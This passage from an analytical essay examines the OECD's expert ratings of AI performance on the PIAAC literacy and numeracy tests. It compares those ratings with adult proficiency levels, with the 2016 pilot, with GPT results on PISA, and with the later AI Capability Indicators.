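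Some of the disagreement also seems to have been about AI itself. In the literacy discussion, the more optimistic experts said a budget of over USD 10 million would be enough to develop systems that could master the test. The pessimists replied that money wasn't the main obstacle and that a general system would need major advances in language processing. Baret and colleagues add that a language specialist who has missed recent advances in computer vision might underrate AI on questions that involve images, and better instructions can't fix that.

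## Comparing the scores with adults, with 2016 and with later AI

According to the back cover of the OECD's 2023 report, AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy. The experts had rated only the test questions, so the OECD had to work out where a system scoring 80% in literacy and 66% in numeracy would rank among the adults who took the test.

### From a score to a share of adults

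The OECD first calculated how much of each test adults would answer correctly, using people in the middle of each proficiency level.

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Level 2 adult | 41% | 52% |
| Level 3 adult | 67% | 74% |
| Level 4 adult | 86% | 90% |
| AI, by majority vote | 80% | 66% |

AI's literacy score falls between those of Level 3 and Level 4 adults. AI performed much like a Level 3 adult on questions up to Level 3 and more like a Level 4 adult on the few harder ones, so the OECD described it as close to Level 3. On average across OECD countries, 54% of adults score below Level 3, 35% score at Level 3 and 10% score higher. The claim about 90% of adults comes from adding the first two groups, allowing for rounding.

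But Level 3 is a wide band, and a system that performs like someone in the middle of it doesn't outperform the people near the top. To beat everyone at Level 3, AI would have to reach the border with Level 4, where an adult would answer roughly 77% of the questions correctly. AI's score of 80% is just above that, but it leaves out three questions on which the experts had no majority. If AI failed all three, its score would be 75%, just below the border.

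The adult and AI percentages also measure different things. An adult's 67% is an average probability of success, while AI's 80% is the share of questions on which most experts voted Yes. Voting reduces each probability to a Yes or No. Suppose a system had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and every expert knew this. They might all choose the 75% rating, every question would count as solvable, and the system would score 100%.

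An adult in the middle of Level 3 will probably answer any given question at Level 2 or below correctly, and almost any at Level 3, but will probably fail the harder ones. If we score this person by the same rule as AI and count each likely success as a solvable question, they get up to 45 of the 57 literacy questions, or 79%, instead of 67%. That is almost the same as AI's score. The comparison therefore supports the description "close to Level 3" well, but not the 90% figure, because a person in the middle of Level 3 outperforms only somewhat more than 70% of adults. This assumes that the experts said Yes whenever they thought success more likely than not. If they required near-certain success, the vote could understate AI's performance.

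The numeracy range of 57–88% reflects two readings of the results, not a margin of error. The OECD judged AI to be close to Level 2 adults on easy and medium questions and similar to Level 3 adults on hard ones. Across OECD countries, 57% of adults are at Level 2 or below and 88% are at Level 3 or below, so the upper figure depends on AI's results on the harder questions alone. On the easiest questions, AI scored 67% while a Level 2 adult would score 89%, so a ranking based on those would put AI behind most adults. The lower end of the range is much easier to defend, because AI's overall score of 66% is only slightly above the border between Levels 2 and 3, at roughly 63%.

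The OECD then used these comparisons to estimate how many workers AI might affect. It found that 59% of workers use literacy skills daily and have a proficiency at or below Level 3. The corresponding shares for numeracy are 27% at or below Level 2 and 44% at or below Level 3. The literacy figure is close to the pilot's 62%, even though the experts had supposedly moved AI from Level 2 to Level 3. The pilot covered a broader set of skills, but the similarity is further evidence that the pilot's headline figure used the upper bound of Level 3.

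None of these workers does only literacy or numeracy tasks. The OECD examined eight other skills, including writing, problem solving and physical work. Fewer than 1% of all workers use literacy daily without any of these skills, while 36% combine it with at least five of them. The OECD also cautioned that AI may not handle everyday tasks as flexibly as a person with the same PIAAC score.

AI's advantage over the average adult also varied with the kind of reading. The experts judged that AI could answer 94% of the questions that involve finding information, compared with 57% for an average adult. On questions that involve evaluating a text or reflecting on it, AI led by only 44% to 37%.

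### Literacy rose and numeracy fell

The follow-up's literacy score was 25 percentage points higher than the pilot's. Since five of the 11 experts were new, the OECD also calculated the scores using only the six who had taken part both times.

| Literacy questions | All experts, 2016 | All experts, 2021 | Six returning experts, 2016 | Six returning experts, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 63% | 93% |
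| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 33% | 76% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 22% | 78% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 48% | 85% |

The returning experts reported a larger rise than the full panels, so the increase can't be due to new members. Five of the six gave higher average ratings in 2021. The sixth, Vasile Rus, lowered his ratings for the same reason as in numeracy. The increase also had an obvious technical reason, since researchers had introduced ELMo, GPT and BERT in 2018. These language models learn from very large amounts of text before developers adapt them to particular tasks.

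The statistical evidence is weaker than the OECD suggests. The OECD compared the experts' average ratings in the two years and called the rise significant, with p-values of 0.08 for the full panels and 0.05 for the returning experts. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The OECD's values fit one-sided tests, which only count differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.15 and 0.10. A one-sided test is defensible because nobody expected AI to get worse at reading, but even then 0.08 misses the usual threshold. The test on the full panels also treats them as two separate groups, although more than half of the experts were in both.

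The numeracy score fell 14 points, from 80% to 66%. It fell 19 points at Level 3 and 35 points at Level 4 and above. Elliott later called the numeracy results "not plausible", since AI could hardly have become worse at mathematics during five years of heavy investment.

The OECD offered three explanations. The dispute over narrow and general systems had lowered some of the ratings. The new panel might have contained more pessimists. The first panel may have overestimated AI because so little research had addressed problems like PIAAC's by 2016. The first panel was also less certain than the new one but agreed more, with an average majority of 74% compared with 62%. This might also be because there was less evidence to argue about.

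The returning experts' ratings support the first two explanations. Their averages in numeracy were as follows:

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Kenneth Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |

Four of the six raised their ratings and Hobbs hardly changed his. Of the follow-up's five strong pessimists, only Rus was among these six, and the other four were newcomers. The average rating across the six rose by 8 points, and without Rus it would have risen by 24. His explanation gives some reason to leave him out, but others may also have interpreted the task differently the second time without saying so. Forbus's increase from 51% to 98% could reflect progress in AI, a narrower idea of the system, or both.

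Between 2016 and 2021, AI's numeracy scores by majority vote of the six experts rose from 54% to 93% at Level 3 and from 20% to 60% at Level 4 and above. But these scores are a poor guide to how much AI had improved, because by 2021 three of the six said Yes to nearly every question, so No could hardly ever win a majority. The OECD found no statistically significant change in the average numeracy ratings, either for the full panels or for the returning experts.

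The OECD concluded that AI's numeracy was unlikely to have changed much between 2016 and 2021. It based this on the group discussion, where experts described a lack of research on mathematical problems expressed in words and pictures. The ratings don't support this conclusion much, since they fell for the full panels but rose for most of the people who rated twice. It seems safer to say that the method failed to measure the change in numeracy.

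### The predictions for 2026

The 11 experts surveyed in 2021 expected, by majority vote, that AI would be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. The four mathematics specialists, who gave a single forecast for the whole numeracy test, agreed.

The three experts who made forecasts for 2026 during the pilot had expected less. According to the OECD, they predicted that AI would solve 91% of Level 3 literacy questions and 80% of the harder ones. In numeracy, they predicted 86% at Level 3 and 40% on the harder questions. The 40% was below the score that the full pilot panel had given the AI of 2016 on the same questions. The three forecasters were also the panel's biggest sceptics about AI's numeracy, which helps explain the lower figure.

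Nobody appears to have published a test of a current model on PIAAC, which would be the obvious way to check the forecasts. The evidence therefore has to come from other tasks.

The OECD ran OpenAI's GPT models on questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, answered 35% of the mathematics questions and GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered 40%, while students averaged 51%. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5 scored 73% in reading and 66% in science, and GPT-4 scored 85% in reading and 84% in science, all above the student average.

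The OECD's figures for mathematics are not entirely consistent. Schleicher's post on the OECD's education blog, *ChatGPT and PISA*, gives 28% for ChatGPT and dates the result to March 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Students were ahead of ChatGPT on either figure.

The PISA results offer a rough check on the experts' ratings of AI at the time. In reading, GPT-3.5 scored 73%, not far from the panel's 80% for PIAAC literacy. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 scored well below the average student, whereas the panel had rated AI above the average adult. The tests differ, and the experts were rating a system that developers had spent up to a year adapting, while GPT-3.5 was a general model. Even so, the results suggest that the pessimistic experts were more accurate about what general systems could do in mathematics in 2022.

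The OECD also had expert ratings for PISA science, which allow a closer comparison. Elliott reports that these ratings closely matched GPT-3.5's performance on the same questions, although the experts gave them in the summer and autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. He concludes that the combined ratings were valid even though individual experts disagreed. This is the best evidence for the method, but it comes from one subject and one model. The OECD had again asked the experts to imagine a system trained for the test. If a general model without that training already matched their ratings, the ratings may have been somewhat too low.

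These results are now out of date. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that AI models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematical problems, by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he had predicted only 32% by the end of the year.

A model that can solve FrontierMath problems will have no trouble with the calculations in PIAAC, such as multiplying a salesperson's miles by a rate. The score also weakens the old objection that AI could only pass a mathematics test with a separate program for each type of question. But FrontierMath doesn't test whether a model can count partly hidden bottles in a photograph or read a value off a chart. One PIAAC literacy question shows a newspaper article with two bar charts, each ranking ten countries on a financial measure, and asks which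 two countries fall within a certain range on one of them. The reasoning is easy once the model has found the right bars. In 2021, the experts split evenly on several questions with graphs because they doubted AI could read the graphs reliably.

The 2021 panel's prediction of full marks by 2026 is probably close to the truth, especially for literacy, where GPT-4 already answered 85% of the PISA questions in 2023. For numeracy, a test on everyday charts, maps and photographs would be more relevant than a harder mathematics benchmark. Such a test couldn't show that the panel had been too cautious, because AI can't score above the 100% it predicted. The pilot's three forecasters made lower predictions, and their 40% for the hardest numeracy questions now looks much too low.

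### Why the OECD turned to direct measures

The AIFS project originally planned to build its measures from expert ratings of human tests. It expected the experts to draw on their knowledge of benchmarks, but didn't plan to use benchmark results directly. Elliott gives several reasons for the move to using them. Experts' ratings often conflicted, and larger panels were expensive and hard to recruit. Experts also repeatedly objected that human tests measure differences that matter between people, which may not be the ones that matter for AI. When they explained what AI could do, they naturally referred to benchmarks and competitions, so it made sense to look at those results directly, especially with potentially thousands available.

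Direct measures raised the same problems that had led the OECD to choose expert ratings. Elliott found the measures scattered across the field, uneven in quality and without a common system of categories. Researchers abandon a benchmark once AI systems have solved it, which makes it hard to follow progress over many years. Most benchmarks have no human results for comparison, and the results that do exist often come from small samples or specialists.

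Elliott therefore kept a role for experts, but that role changes as AI develops. When a task is far too hard for AI, nobody builds a benchmark for it, so expert judgement is the only source of information. Once researchers start working on the task, benchmarks become the main source, but experts still have to choose among them, explain their limits and combine their results. After AI has solved the task, researchers stop testing it, and the OECD has to rely on expert judgement again.

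This division of labour assumes that experts agree about tasks that are clearly too easy or too hard. The PIAAC literacy ratings fit that assumption, but the numeracy ratings don't, because the experts were least certain about the questions people find easiest.

### The AI Capability Indicators

The project's main product so far is the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD published in beta in June 2025 after five years of work with more than 50 experts. They cover nine areas of human ability, including language, creativity, problem solving and handling objects. Each area has a five-level scale, from abilities that AI achieved long ago to those it would need to fully match humans.

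According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a group of 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and testing specialists built the scales by linking benchmark results to human abilities, and another 25 researchers reviewed the work. The indicators still depend on expert judgement. Experts now decide what a benchmark result means and which level of ability it represents, rather than voting on whether AI could answer a particular question.

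The beta ratings cover only systems released by the end of 2024. Large language models were rated at Level 3 for language but at Level 1 for problem solving, where older systems based on explicit rules reached Level 2. AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system, helped AI reach Level 3 for creativity. The OECD concluded that AI was still well behind humans on every scale. That judgement predates the reasoning models of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and the mathematical results that Todd describes, so it is a poor guide to AI at the end of 2026.

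The indicators cover much more of human work than PIAAC does, but they lack its most useful feature for policy, which is data on how many adults reach each level. With that data, the OECD could at least try to calculate what share of the population AI outperforms. Level 3 on the indicators' language scale, for example, describes what an AI system can do, but there is no count of how many adults are at that level.

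The OECD planned to update the scales in early 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping them current as one of the project's two priorities for that year. The OECD has also published a technical volume that documents how it developed the nine scales, responds to early criticism and adds a draft scale for consciousness, which the beta version omitted. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) maps the scales to occupations. It finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision, but that the actual effects will also depend on how employers adopt the technology and how governments regulate it.
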